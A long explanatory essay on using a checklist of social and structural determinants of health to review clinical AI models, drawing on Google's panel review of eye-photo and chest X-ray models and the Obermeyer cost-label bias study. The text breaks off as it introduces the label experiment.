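# Using social and structural determinants of health as a checklist for reviewing clinical AI models

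## What determinants of health are and how they became a checklist

Social determinants of health are the conditions affecting health in which people live and get care, such as income, housing, insurance and transport. Structural determinants of health are the laws, policies, payment systems and forms of discrimination that determine who lives and gets care in which conditions. Both affect what medical records contain. For example, a person without insurance may have fewer tests on file, and a person who lives beside a busy road may have more asthma attacks. Clinical AI models learn from those records, so their medical predictions can reflect patients' social circumstances.

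Researchers at Google trained a model to judge from photographs of the outer eye whether a person had low hemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood), then looked for visible features that affected its predictions. One was eyeliner on the upper eyelid, although eyeliner has no effect on blood. The clinicians who reviewed the finding suggested that people who menstruate, which can cause anemia, wear more eye makeup. Social scientists asked who was in the dataset and what else might be associated with both makeup and anemia. Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) report the case in *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI*, along with a checklist of 27 influences on health at four levels, from national policy to the individual patient. They wrote the checklist for a panel review, a four-phase discussion among clinicians, social scientists and AI researchers.

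### The theories behind the levels

The dispute over whether differences in health come from bodies or from circumstances is much older than AI. Krieger (2001) recounts that in the 1830s and 1840s, the majority view in the United States was that innate inferiority caused the poor health of Black Americans. James McCune Smith and James Rock, two of the country's first credentialled African American physicians, attributed the same poor health to slavery. Anyone who reads a model's output today faces a similar choice between explanations, and Bennett and colleagues drew on three bodies of theory to help reviewers with it.

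The World Health Organization's 2010 framework, *A conceptual framework for action on the social determinants of health* (Solar and Irwin, 2010), starts from labor markets, schools, political institutions and welfare policy, which sort people into social positions by income, education, occupation, class, gender and race. A person's position then shapes their housing and working conditions, stress and social support, diet and smoking, and medical care, which Solar and Irwin call intermediary determinants. People in lower positions are exposed to more hazards, suffer more from the same hazard, and lose more when they fall ill. Illness can also lower a person's position, for example by making them lose their job. So when a model links low income to a disease, the low income may be a cause of the disease or a result of it.

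Solar and Irwin insist on separating the causes of health from the causes of its unequal distribution. They note that gaps between groups have persisted alongside policies that raised average income and schooling. The line between the two kinds of cause is less settled. They count income and occupation as structural because these determine a person's social rank, while people ordinarily treat income as one of the conditions of life. Bennett and colleagues avoid the question by sorting their list only by level.

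Unlike many earlier frameworks, this one also treats the health system itself as a determinant. This may be its most useful feature for AI, because the health system also produces the records. A clinic that is hard to reach both harms its patients and leaves gaps in their records.

The levels go back to the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied how children develop. Bronfenbrenner (1977), in *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development*, described a person's surroundings as a nested set of structures:

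- A microsystem is an immediate setting with the person in it, such as a home, school or workplace, and the relations there.
- A mesosystem consists of the links among those settings. For a 12-year-old these typically run between family, school and friends.
- An exosystem consists of structures that do not contain the person but influence what goes on in the settings that do. Local government, transport and the mass media are examples.
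- The macrosystem is the pattern behind all of these, the laws and unwritten customs that make one classroom in a society work much like another.

For a patient, the examination room is a microsystem. The insurer's office that sets the fee for the visit belongs to the exosystem, and the patient will probably never see it. The law on what the insurer must cover belongs to the macrosystem.

Krieger, a social epidemiologist at Harvard, first proposed ecosocial theory in 1994 to explain how society affects the body. The theory is based on embodiment, meaning that people biologically incorporate the material and social world they live in, from conception to death. She uses it to explain the higher rate of hypertension among African Americans. Segregation concentrates poverty and leaves neighborhoods without good supermarkets. Old housing and nearby traffic expose residents to lead, which damages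 the kidneys. Experiencing or expecting discrimination repeatedly triggers the body's stress response, and companies market high-alcohol drinks to Black communities. Doctors detect and manage hypertension less well in Black patients. By contrast, community resources and laws against discrimination lower the risk.

Most of these pathways change blood pressure itself. Poorer detection also changes the record, because high blood pressure isn't diagnosed if nobody measures it. The same discrimination can therefore raise the true rate of hypertension in a group and lower the recorded rate, and a model trained on diagnoses has data only on the net result. In 2001, Krieger counted fewer than 25 epidemiological studies of the bodily effects of racial discrimination, and said that researchers had studied few of her proposed pathways extensively. She offered the theory's main concepts as a "mental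 checklist" for research, a source of hypotheses to test, and Bennett and colleagues used their own list in much the same way.

### The checklist

Bennett and colleagues print the items as bare phrases; the illustrations beside them here are not theirs.

| Level | Item | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Society and policy | Healthcare payment structures/reimbursement | Which tests an insurer pays for |
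| | Recommendations for screening/treatment | The age at which a guideline starts mammograms |
| | Changes in regulation of medical devices | A new safety rule that retires older scanners |
| | Changes in medical device design trends | Newer cameras with different contrast |
| | Economic and social policies | Housing subsidies, the minimum wage |
| | Structural discrimination | Residential segregation |
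| Community | Access to care | Distance to the nearest specialist |
| | Insurance coverage | The share of residents without a plan |
| | Trust in healthcare | People who delay a visit after past mistreatment |
| | Acceptance and trust in new technology | Reluctance to use an online patient portal |
| | Access to transportation | No bus to the imaging center |
| | Community safety | Streets where people avoid walking |
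| | Health promotion | A local screening drive |
| Organizational | Average appointment length | Ten minutes or thirty to take a history |
| | Tech innovation / implementation | A hospital's switch to a new record system |
| | Willingness to change | Staff who keep an old routine after a guideline changes |
| | Physical space where technology is used | Lighting in the room with the camera |
| | Quality of care | How often someone follows up an abnormal result |
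| | Disparities in screening and treatment | Doctors who test one group less often |
| Individual | Medication adherence | Skipped doses |
| | Biological / genetic factors | An inherited blood disorder |
| | Language and literacy | A questionnaire in the patient's second language |
| | Patient interactions with tech | Movement during a scan |
| | Physician / staff interactions with tech | How a technician positions the patient |
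| | Exposure to discrimination | Repeated insults or refusals of service |
| | Food security | Food that runs out before payday |
| | Affordability of care | A prescription left at the pharmacy |

The items are prompts for discussion. Bennett and colleagues call the list non-exhaustive and attach no weights, scores or pass mark, so reporting that a model passed 25 of 27 items would make no sense. The list also includes biology, so reviewers can still consider it as a rival explanation.

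The level assigned to each item is partly a matter of choice. Insurance coverage is listed under community, although policy largely decides who has it. Discrimination appears both as a structure in society and as an individual experience, and arguably also at the organizational level, in the item on disparities in screening. Money is a factor at all four levels, since reimbursement rules can influence how long appointments last, who has coverage and what a patient can afford. A reviewer who finds one of these financial factors should probably check the others.

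Figueroa, Torkamaan and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Health Recommender Systems to Promote Health Equity*, divide the levels differently, into individual, interpersonal, community and societal, with family, friends and colleagues at the interpersonal level. The checklist has no interpersonal level and no item for family or carers, which is a real gap if a reviewer wants to know, for example, why some patients keep their appointments. *A fRAmework of the DetermInants of Arts aNd Cultural Engagement (RADIANCE)*, which concerns who takes part in the arts, takes from ecosocial theory the view that levels are ways of organizing ideas and that lower levels need not sit inside higher ones. It seems right to read the checklist this way too. The level is mostly a guide to where a reviewer can look for evidence, whether in a statute, area statistics, a clinic's schedule or a conversation with patients.

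In an interview with Harvard Public Health, Krieger described a criticism from Latin American social medicine that talk of "social determinants" reduces them to risk factors and hides who is doing the determining. A checklist can create the same problem if a panel writes down only "structural discrimination". The panel also needs to name the rule or practice it suspects.

### How a determinant reaches a model's predictions

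Developers train a clinical model on many past cases. Each case has inputs, such as a photograph or laboratory values, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. Determinants can affect the model through which people are in the data, how staff measured them, and which outcome developers chose as the label.

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the people in a dataset differ systematically from those a model will serve. In *Digital pathways connecting social and biological factors to health outcomes and equity*, Cui (2025) points out that mistrust and lack of access keep marginalized groups out of clinical trials, and so out of the data that trials produce. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a hospital in the southern United States where diabetes is unusually common. A model trained there may predict related illnesses at rates that do not fit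 a population with less diabetes.

How much harm this does depends on why people are missing. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) used causal diagrams to work through the possible reasons, assuming an ideal model that has access to each person's group.

If people are missing from the data because of characteristics the model uses as inputs, such as age or group membership, an ideal model still gets the risks right, because within each age and group the people present resemble those absent. If sick people are more likely than healthy people to enter the data, equally so in every group, the predicted risks are too high, but a given score still corresponds to the same real risk in every group. The problem is more serious when entry depends on both illness and group. For instance, if sick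 people from one district reach the hospital while sick people from another stay at home, the same score corresponds to different real risks in the two districts. Barriers of insurance, transport and trust seem likely to produce this last pattern.

Measurement bias arises when the same condition is recorded differently in different groups. Bennett and colleagues note that poorer patients may attend clinics that keep records differently, and that patients who cannot navigate an online system leave fewer reports of their own symptoms. Electronic records also misclassify race more often for Black patients than for White patients, which makes later comparisons between the two groups less reliable. Collecting more data from the same clinics does not help. Pfohl and colleagues point out that a model can predict the recorded data accurately and still be wrong about the patients, and that nobody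 can detect this from the data without knowing how the bias arose. That knowledge has to come from outside the dataset, which is the best argument for a checklist.

The label matters because it is often a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of one that nobody measured. One widely used algorithm was built to use the cost of care as a proxy for illness, although people with poor access to care have lower costs than equally sick people with good access. Even a diagnosis is a proxy for disease, because it requires a visit, a test and a clinician who thought to order the test.

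Whatever the route, the usual mistake in reading the result is to overlook a confounder, a factor that influences two things and so makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. Krieger describes a case in which researchers had linked the number of children a woman has to her risk of melanoma and attributed the link to pregnancy hormones. A later study found the same link in men. Pregnancy could hardly explain that, so something else about family size had to be involved. For thyroid cancer and Hodgkin's disease, the link held only in women, so pregnancy remained a possible explanation.

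### Scores and error rates

Two measures of performance are common in this field. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the condition above a random case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that the model flags because they score above a given threshold. Developers often compute such measures separately for each group and treat a gap between groups as a sign of unfairness.

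False positive rates can differ between groups even when a model estimates everyone's risk exactly. In a hypothetical example, each person's risk of a disease is either 10% or 40%, and the model flags anyone above 30%. In a rich district of 1,000 people, 200 have the higher risk. The model flags all 200, including 120 who do not have the disease. The district has 840 healthy residents, so the false positive rate is 14%. In a poor district of the same size, 500 people have the higher risk, and the model flags 300 of the 750 healthy residents, a rate of 40%. The AUC is nearly the same, at 0.68 in the rich district and 0.70 in the poor one.

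Pfohl and colleagues prove the general point: when groups differ in their real distribution of risk, the best possible model will not usually perform equally on all of them. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable test of fairness where the data reflect real disparities. In the invented case the model needs no repair, and the thing to investigate is why so many people in the poor district are at high risk. (They add that an accurate model can still widen disparities, depending on what a clinic does with its predictions.)

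### Why race and sex are not enough

Most fairness research compares groups by race, sex, gender or age. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons miss causes that vary within a group. Their position paper, *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, first appeared in 2025. They examined about 54,000 screening mammograms from one American healthcare system. Among White women, the median age at first mammogram differed by nearly five years between the system's poorer and richer areas, although the system used a single screening guideline. A review by race and sex would miss this difference because it would put all these women in the same group.

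The gap is consistent with poor transport or access to care, but Tang and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause. When they simulated women in the poor region starting screening at the ages usual in the rich one, early detections rose from about 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 women screened, or roughly 7%.

Their definition of a social determinant is stricter than the checklist's. A determinant must belong to a context, such as a neighborhood, an institution or a policy, and social forces must shape how it varies between contexts. School funding qualifies, but a zip code does not, because it is only a label and cannot itself be improved. Medication adherence and genetic factors are not social determinants by this standard. The checklist's looser definition suits a panel better because the panel's job is to think of explanations, but the stricter one is useful afterwards for identifying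 what could be changed.

One objection is that the effects of race, properly modeled, already include these determinants. Tang and colleagues reply that a statistical comparison between races does not show what would happen if a neighborhood got a clinic, and that many features of a place harm its residents whatever their race. This reply is convincing, but it is not a reason to drop comparisons by race, and the paper's theoretical model deliberately leaves out discrimination within a region or a school.

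Srivathsa and Rose (2026), in *Perspective*, compare a catalog of known harms from algorithms with a framework of social drivers of health (another name for social determinants). They conclude that a range of those harms ultimately affect people's health through the social drivers, especially structural ones. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* describes a feedback loop in which biased decisions made with an algorithm's help can affect healthcare and society, and so sustain the inequalities behind the original bias. Srivathsa and Rose therefore want developers to consider social drivers at every stage of building a model, with training in structural analysis and in collaboration with the communities concerned. They doubt that this will always produce a better model. In many cases, they write, an algorithm that promotes equity may not exist, and the remedy is to address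 the root causes of the inequity.

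## How a panel uses the checklist: eye photographs and chest X-rays

Bennett and colleagues developed their panel review on a single project at Google, which produced the eyeliner finding. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues published the project's results in April 2024, in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. Eight weeks later, Bennett and colleagues posted their account of the review, with the checklist.

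The project covered eight prediction tasks on three kinds of image: photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. Doctors already do some of these tasks from the same images, such as finding cataracts, but they aren't trained to do others, such as telling a person's race from a chest X-ray.

### Choosing the reviewers

A panel needs five kinds of expertise, according to Bennett and colleagues:

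- the type of data
- the settings where staff collected the data
- the fields in which people might apply the findings, such as healthcare or research
- design research in public health, healthcare or medical devices
- causal inference, the methods for telling causes from mere correlations

The expertise can come from academic training, from practice or from lived experience, so a patient could qualify.

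The Google panel had nine members: two machine learning engineers, a scientist who had worked across many medical specialties, a radiologist, two ophthalmologists, a researcher who studies how patients and staff use medical devices, and two social scientists with backgrounds in epidemiology and health equity. Seven members reviewed the X-rays and eight reviewed the eye images. The organizers considered adding experts in social work, infectious disease, genetic epidemiology and industrial engineering, but decided these models did not require them. A genetic epidemiologist might have helped with the finding on bones and race described below.

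All nine panel members worked for Google as employees or contractors, and some had built the models under review. The panel therefore included people who could answer questions about the data, but its review was not an independent audit.

### Where the attributes come from

Image models are usually explained with heatmaps, which show where the influential pixels are but not what about them matters. StylEx, an earlier technique from Google researchers, instead produces altered copies of an image. The researchers train an image generator on the same pictures as the model. Training penalizes the generator for unrealistic images, for copies that differ from the original, and for copies that change the model's prediction. Because of the last penalty, the generator has to reproduce even subtle features that the model relies on. The finished generator has 5,952 internal settings that each alter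 some aspect of the picture. Lang and colleagues discarded 2,048 settings that tended to make coarse changes, then turned each of the others up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images. They kept a setting if it shifted the predicted probability by more than 0.15, in a consistent direction, in at least roughly 10% of the images in both classes or 20% in one. Panelists see each of these settings, called attributes, as a short animation in which, for example, eyeliner grows thicker and thinner while the prediction changes.

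For most tasks, the researchers also trained the model to predict sex and whether the person was over 60. They could then check whether an attribute changed those predictions too.

The evidence for a finding's effect on the model is therefore stronger than the evidence for its explanation. The researchers showed by experiment that thicker eyeliner raises the model's prediction of low hemoglobin, provided the generator changed nothing else in the picture. The panel's job is to interpret why eyeliner and low hemoglobin go together in the data.

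| Images | Prediction | AUC | Attributes that passed the filter | Discussed in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| | High blood sugar | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| | Low hemoglobin | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| | Smoking | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| | High blood pressure | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
| | Black race | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |
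| Total | | | 42 | 15 |

Lang and colleagues meant to explain only models with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, so that there would be something meaningful to explain. The models for blood sugar and smoking had AUCs well below that.

The panel did not have time to discuss all 42 attributes. Lang and colleagues report that one expert in each field chose which to discuss, looking for changes that were easy to see, did not duplicate one another and appeared realistic, for instance physiologically plausible. Checking for plausibility is a sensible way to remove images that the generator has garbled, but it may also remove attributes that come from a hospital's equipment or a social custom, which a panel like this most needs to see. Eyeliner was one such attribute that still made the shortlist. The panel did not examine the other 27 attributes in detail. Bennett and colleagues write that it discussed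 all of the attributes, presumably meaning all those on the shortlist.

### Four phases and four categories

Panelists began with some practice material from a model that tells cats from dogs, where the attributes were things like ear shape. They also received background on each medical dataset. The review of each attribute then had four phases:

1. The clinicians and AI researchers agree on a plain description of what changes in the image, such as "eyelid margins become paler." The clinicians add any medical link they know of.
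2. The social scientists and the device researcher read these notes. Each adds evidence for or against the medical explanation, and they write questions about the quality of the data, how staff collected it, the statistics and the historical context.
3. The whole panel takes up the questions and proposes reasons why the attribute helps the model predict.
4. The panel weighs the evidence, agrees on a summary and assigns the finding to a category.

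The checklist is most useful in the middle two phases. The organizers wrote prompts at its four levels, including some about the layout of hospital rooms and the experience of using an imaging device. Before meeting, all the panelists read one another's notes and searched the literature in their own fields. Where several explanations had support, Lang and colleagues recorded the alternatives rather than force a consensus. Starting with the clinicians helps panelists who cannot read an X-ray, but it also means that a medical explanation always comes first and the social scientists have to argue against it.

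Bennett and colleagues sort the findings into four categories:

- **Known association.** Less prominent blood vessels on the white of the eye raised the prediction of low hemoglobin. Doctors have long used this sign of anemia, and social factors are unlikely to explain it.
- **Known in the clinical literature, but could warrant further statistical examination.** Wider retinal veins raised the prediction that a person smokes. Earlier studies had found the same link, but smoking, heart disease and diabetes overlap so much that it is hard to say which of them widens the veins.
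- **Novel association that warrants further investigation.** More conspicuous bones on an X-ray raised the prediction that the patient was Black.
- **Strong likelihood of confounding or other bias, with further investigation highly recommended.** Larger upper lungs lowered the prediction that the patient was Black.

Several other attributes were familiar to doctors, including the spokes of a cataract, a dimmer reflection from the retina, narrowed retinal arteries in people with high blood pressure, an enlarged left side of the heart and a widened or prominent aorta. These are useful as controls because they show that StylEx can recover real medical signs. But heart disease differs widely between racial groups, so the panelists wanted to know whether the link between an enlarged heart and an abnormal X-ray would hold in a dataset with a different mix of disease.

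Two attributes in the eye images might be new to medicine. Paler eyelid margins made a model more likely to predict high blood sugar, possibly because disease of the oil glands in the eyelid is more common in people with diabetes. The panel also listed irritants, medication, hygiene and makeup as possible causes. In the retinal images, more visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, made a model more likely to predict that a person was male. Earlier research suggested the opposite, and the panel suspected that the men and women in this dataset differed in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation.

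The categories describe how well the panel understands an association, but not whether the model is safe to use. Three of the four end with a suggestion for more research. The boundaries between categories are also debatable. For example, the panel called the link between bones and race novel, although it knew of published studies reporting that average bone density differs between racial groups.

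### Eyeliner and low hemoglobin

The description of the eyeliner attribute became more precise as more people looked at it. The machine learning researchers called it eye makeup, and the medical expert took the makeup as a sign of sex. The wider panel noticed that the animations changed only black eyeliner, so the social scientists asked about people with darker skin and people who use other colors, and whether age might also be involved.

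Lang and colleagues had some direct evidence for the sex-based explanation, because thickening the eyeliner also raised the model's predicted probability that the person was female. As a further test, the panel suggested looking at one sex at a time. If eyeliner helps the model only by indicating that a person is female, it should not help when everyone being compared is a woman.

In *Discovering novel systemic biomarkers in photos of the external eye*, Babenko, Traynis and colleagues (2022) built the model that the StylEx project later adapted. They tested it on 4,729 patients from Los Angeles clinics that had supplied no training data. It detected low hemoglobin with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a simple statistical model that used age, sex, race or ethnicity, and years with diabetes. A photograph model that had learned only to recognize women could not have beaten a model that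 was given each patient's sex. The improvement was also nearly the same when men and women were analyzed separately.

So eyeliner probably has only a small effect on the model's predictions, and much of the signal seems to be color. When Babenko and colleagues shrank the photographs to five pixels by five, too coarse to show an eyelid, the model still did better than the statistical model. Paleness is a genuine sign of anemia, but it may be harder to detect in some people. In a second test on patients in the Atlanta area, the AUC fell to 0.74, and performance tended to be worse for Black patients. Babenko and colleagues suggest that pigment in the skin or iris may weaken the signal, though they had few cases in each subgroup. If they are right, the weaker signal matters more to patients than the eyeliner does, and a panel that looked only at the most striking attribute could miss it.

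The panel reached its explanation by using general knowledge and looking closely at the pictures. No item on the checklist mentions cosmetics, sex or age.

### Blood sugar and the patients who had left

A corneal arcus is a pale ring near the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. It appeared as an attribute in the model that predicts poor control of diabetes, defined as an HbA1c of 9% or more. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. A thicker ring lowered the model's prediction. The clinicians did not know this when they first saw the animation, and they expected a thicker ring to raise the prediction because people with thicker rings are older and blood sugar tends to get worse with age.

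The ring was linked to age in this model, since thickening it also raised the prediction that the person was over 60. Researchers who had worked with the dataset helped explain why its older patients would have better blood sugar. The photographs came from a diabetes eye-screening program in Los Angeles County, whose clinics mainly serve uninsured and low-income patients. The program refers people with serious diabetic eye disease to other practitioners, and these people tend to have high HbA1c. The older patients who remain in the program are therefore healthier than older people with diabetes in general. This is survivorship bias, a form of selection bias. Lang and colleagues checked the explanation by plotting HbA1c and rates of diabetic eye disease against age.

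This is the panel's most convincing result because the panel explained the surprising direction by a particular practice of a particular program, and the researchers could check that explanation in data they already had. In a clinic that keeps its sickest patients, a model trained on these photographs might treat a sign of old age as a sign of good blood sugar. A panel made up only of eye doctors and engineers from elsewhere would probably have had no way to know about the referrals, which is a good reason to include people who know where the data came from.

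The clinicians first came up with a sensible medical explanation for the opposite of what the model had learned. If they had known the correct direction from the start, they might have found an equally sensible explanation for it, and nobody would have looked at the referrals.

### Dark X-rays, large lungs and visible bones

Staff normally take a chest X-ray with the patient standing in a radiology room and the beam passing from back to front (the posteroanterior, or PA, view). If the patient is too ill to get up, they bring a portable machine to the bed and the beam passes from front to back (the anteroposterior, or AP, view). Bedside images vary more in exposure, and the patients are usually sicker.

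Lang and colleagues found that making an X-ray darker raised the model's prediction that it was abnormal. (They call the dark images overexposed in their results and underexposed in their abstract; "overexposed" fits dark images.) The panel's main explanation was that a dark image suggests a bedside X-ray, and therefore an ill patient, whatever the lungs look like. The panel also asked whether hospitals had changed their procedures during the COVID-19 pandemic, whether digital machines produce darker images than film, and whether exposure varied with the technician, the site or the patients' income. These questions come from at least three levels of the checklist, and somebody could look up records to investigate each one.

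One possible remedy is to train a separate model for each view. A model could then no longer use darkness to identify which patients were in bed, although darkness might still reflect differences between hospitals.

The other X-ray model predicted whether a patient was Black, using images from a hospital in Boston and the race that patients reported at admission. Clinics don't need such a model, but researchers can use it to find which features of an X-ray vary with race in a dataset. A diagnostic model might learn the same features.

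Larger upper lungs made this model less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Enlarged lungs are a typical sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a clinician on the panel noted that COPD is more common in White populations. But the social scientists' review reported that doctors screen Black patients for COPD less often and miss more of their cases, so the recorded rates are unreliable. The panel concluded that the finding was probably confounded by these disparities.

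The objection is a good answer to the clinician's argument, but it does not explain the finding. The model's inputs were images and its label was self-reported race, so training used no COPD diagnoses. A missed diagnosis does not change the size of a lung on an X-ray. Underdiagnosis could matter only by affecting who got an X-ray, for example if doctors referred White patients with COPD to the hospital more often than equally ill Black patients. The panel came close to this point when it asked whether the association would persist if referral rates were equal. Before accepting a suspicion drawn from the checklist, reviewers need to trace how the determinant could affect the model's particular inputs and label.

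The finding on bones was harder to interpret. Bones that stand out more clearly may be denser, and studies have reported higher average bone density in Black populations. The panel refused to conclude that the difference was innate. It argued that race is a social classification, that medicine has a long history of presenting racial inequality as biology, and that the dataset had no information on nutrition or environmental exposures. It proposed adding this information and analyzing age groups separately.

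That caution is reasonable, and it should apply to social explanations as well as biological ones. Lang and colleagues write in their discussion that biological and lifestyle factors cannot fully explain the association, citing a study in which differences in bone density persisted after adjustment for such factors. A difference that remains after adjustment could have social causes, or biological ones that nobody measured. In its notes, the panel is more careful and leaves the cause open. Krieger's idea of embodiment is useful here because it allows a difference in bone to be physically real and still have a social origin.

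### The collarbones and a failed prediction

In the same model, collarbones that sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs raised the prediction that a patient was Black. The panel offered the patient's position as an explanation. Collarbones usually appear higher on bedside images than on standing ones. Black patients in the United States are hospitalized at higher rates, so the panel expected them to have more bedside images. This would connect unequal health, and the unequal care behind it, to a visible feature of the X-ray.

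But the explanation predicts the wrong direction. If Black patients had more bedside images, higher collarbones should have raised the prediction that a patient was Black. Lang and colleagues counted the images of each kind:

| Patients | Bedside (AP) images | Standing (PA) images | Share at the bedside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16,015 | 7,232 | 68.9% |
| White | 79,752 | 25,292 | 75.9% |
| Asian | 3,757 | 1,450 | 72.1% |
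| Hispanic | 5,136 | 2,625 | 66.1% |

Black patients had a smaller share of bedside images than White patients. This simple count contradicted a plausible social explanation that had published evidence behind it.

One weak step was the inference from the population to the dataset. The images came from a hospital's critical care units, so most of the patients had already been admitted. A higher rate of hospitalization would bring more Black patients into the dataset, but it would not determine how often staff X-rayed them in bed.

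The count also has limits because it covers images rather than patients, and someone who spends weeks in intensive care can contribute many bedside images. The panel had suggested comparing the number of images per patient. A rough calculation from the published totals gives about 3.1 for White patients and 2.6 for Black patients. White patients in this hospital may have been sicker or stayed longer, or doctors may have ordered more X-rays for equally sick White patients. The totals aren't detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

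The technical half of the explanation still applies, but with the groups reversed. Lang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate higher collarbones with patients who are not Black, because White patients had more bedside images and those images show higher collarbones. They also considered a curved upper spine, which often accompanies low bone density and makes the collarbones appear lower. Low bone density is less common in Black patients, so this explanation also predicted the opposite of what they found. They conclude that a complete explanation needs further investigation.

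The counts also suggest that the view cannot be the whole explanation. Standing images make up 31.1% of Black patients' images and 24.9% of everyone else's. A model that used only the view to tell the two groups apart would have an AUC of (1 + 0.311 − 0.249) / 2, or about 0.53, while the actual model reached 0.96. Going from a bedside to a standing image multiplies the odds that the patient is Black by about 1.36. If a model's probabilities are accurate and it treats the view as a separate piece of evidence, this change in view can shift its prediction by at most 0.08. To pass the filter, an attribute had to change predictions by more than 0.15 in a fair share of images. The comparison is rough, because the model may have been overconfident and the generator may have moved the collarbones further than real patients' positions do. Still, something besides the view was probably involved. Later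 experiments tested the effect of X-ray view on race predictions more directly.

In June, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) summarized the project differently on Google's research blog, in a post with the same title as the paper, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They write that they "verified" that the racial mix differed between the two views, in a direction "consistent with the observed attribute." This is correct, but they leave out that the panel had expected the opposite, so a reader would take the count as confirmation of the panel's reasoning. In the paper, the panel had to give up its first explanation because of that count.

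The paper's version is much more useful for planning a review. It shows that an explanation based on real inequalities can be wrong about a given dataset, just as a biological one can. It also shows that the check may take little work, since the view of each X-ray was already recorded. Before settling on a category, panels should write down which direction each explanation predicts and compare that with counts from the data.

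### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Lang and colleagues state that their method cannot establish causes. The data are observational, the usual conditions for inferring a cause from such data do not hold, and often nobody knows whether a supposed cause came before its effect. The method is meant for understanding models and datasets, and may not explain why a model gave a particular patient its result. For some attributes, the experts could see that something in the image changed but couldn't describe it or say why it mattered.

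StylEx also limits which models a panel can review this way. It works well on images with a standard format, such as X-rays, but can perform poorly on photographs of skin, where the background, lighting and distance vary. Training one generator took eight days on four specialized processors. A panel could still apply the same four phases of discussion to findings from another method.

The nine panelists had varied backgrounds, but Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not deliberately recruit for social identity or lived experience. Because racism persists in healthcare, they write, it would have been prudent to seek out Black panelists who had experienced it. They suggest inviting patient advocates and community members in future. They also warn that the discussion depends on mutual respect and a skilled facilitator, since panelists can become defensive or rely on their status.

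Lang and colleagues believe technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed some of these associations. They did not test this by running a second panel without social scientists, and the evidence on whether different reviewers notice different problems comes from other studies. Most of the panel's explanations also remain untested. Bennett and colleagues say each needs quantitative research to confirm it, which may be difficult because few datasets record political and geographic conditions alongside patients' health.

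## Society and policy: when payment rules shape the outcome a model learns

Policies are easier to investigate than most determinants, even when a dataset doesn't mention them, because they are written down and dated. A reviewer can read the coverage rules or the screening guideline and work out whose records they would have changed.

The best place to start is the label. Google's models mostly predicted things that exist whether or not anyone pays for them, such as a cataract or a low hemoglobin level. Many models in hospitals and insurance companies instead predict a cost, a billing code or the length of a stay, which depend on somebody providing a service and somebody else agreeing to pay for it. The reviewer finds the database field the developers used as the label, then asks what event creates an entry there, who had to approve or pay for that event, and under which rule. The reviewer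 can then imagine two equally ill patients whom the rule treats differently and check whether their labels would differ.

Drawing these steps as a diagram helps. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend including factors missing from the data, such as access to care, and openly stating what the developers assume about them.

### Predicting cost to find illness

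Many American health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

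The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had the algorithm's scores, inputs and label, as well as the patients' later medical records, a combination outside researchers rarely get. The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as White, all of them insured. The algorithm used each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs from the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

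Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than White patients, who averaged 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia.

Yet the algorithm predicted its cost label well, so an audit that only compared predictions with recorded costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

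The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of their spending went to inpatient surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and child care, discrimination, and distrust of the health system, but they did not measure how much each contributed. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference.

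A reviewer who looked only at average spending would have missed this shortfall. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. The shortfall appears only when equally sick patients are compared.

An invented example shows how an accurate model can produce this result. Two patients have equally severe diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One lives near a specialist clinic and will cost $12,000 next year. The other can't take time off work for appointments and will cost $7,500. The model predicts both figures exactly. The care program accepts anyone above $10,000, so it takes the first patient and rejects the second, who probably needs the extra appointments more. If the label were the number of chronic conditions and the program accepted anyone with three or more, it would take both.

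To estimate how many patients the disparity affected, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity, but a new algorithm probably couldn't achieve it, because the simulation used patients' later health, which can't be known in advance.

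Their experiment with different labels is a better guide to what a developer could do. They trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

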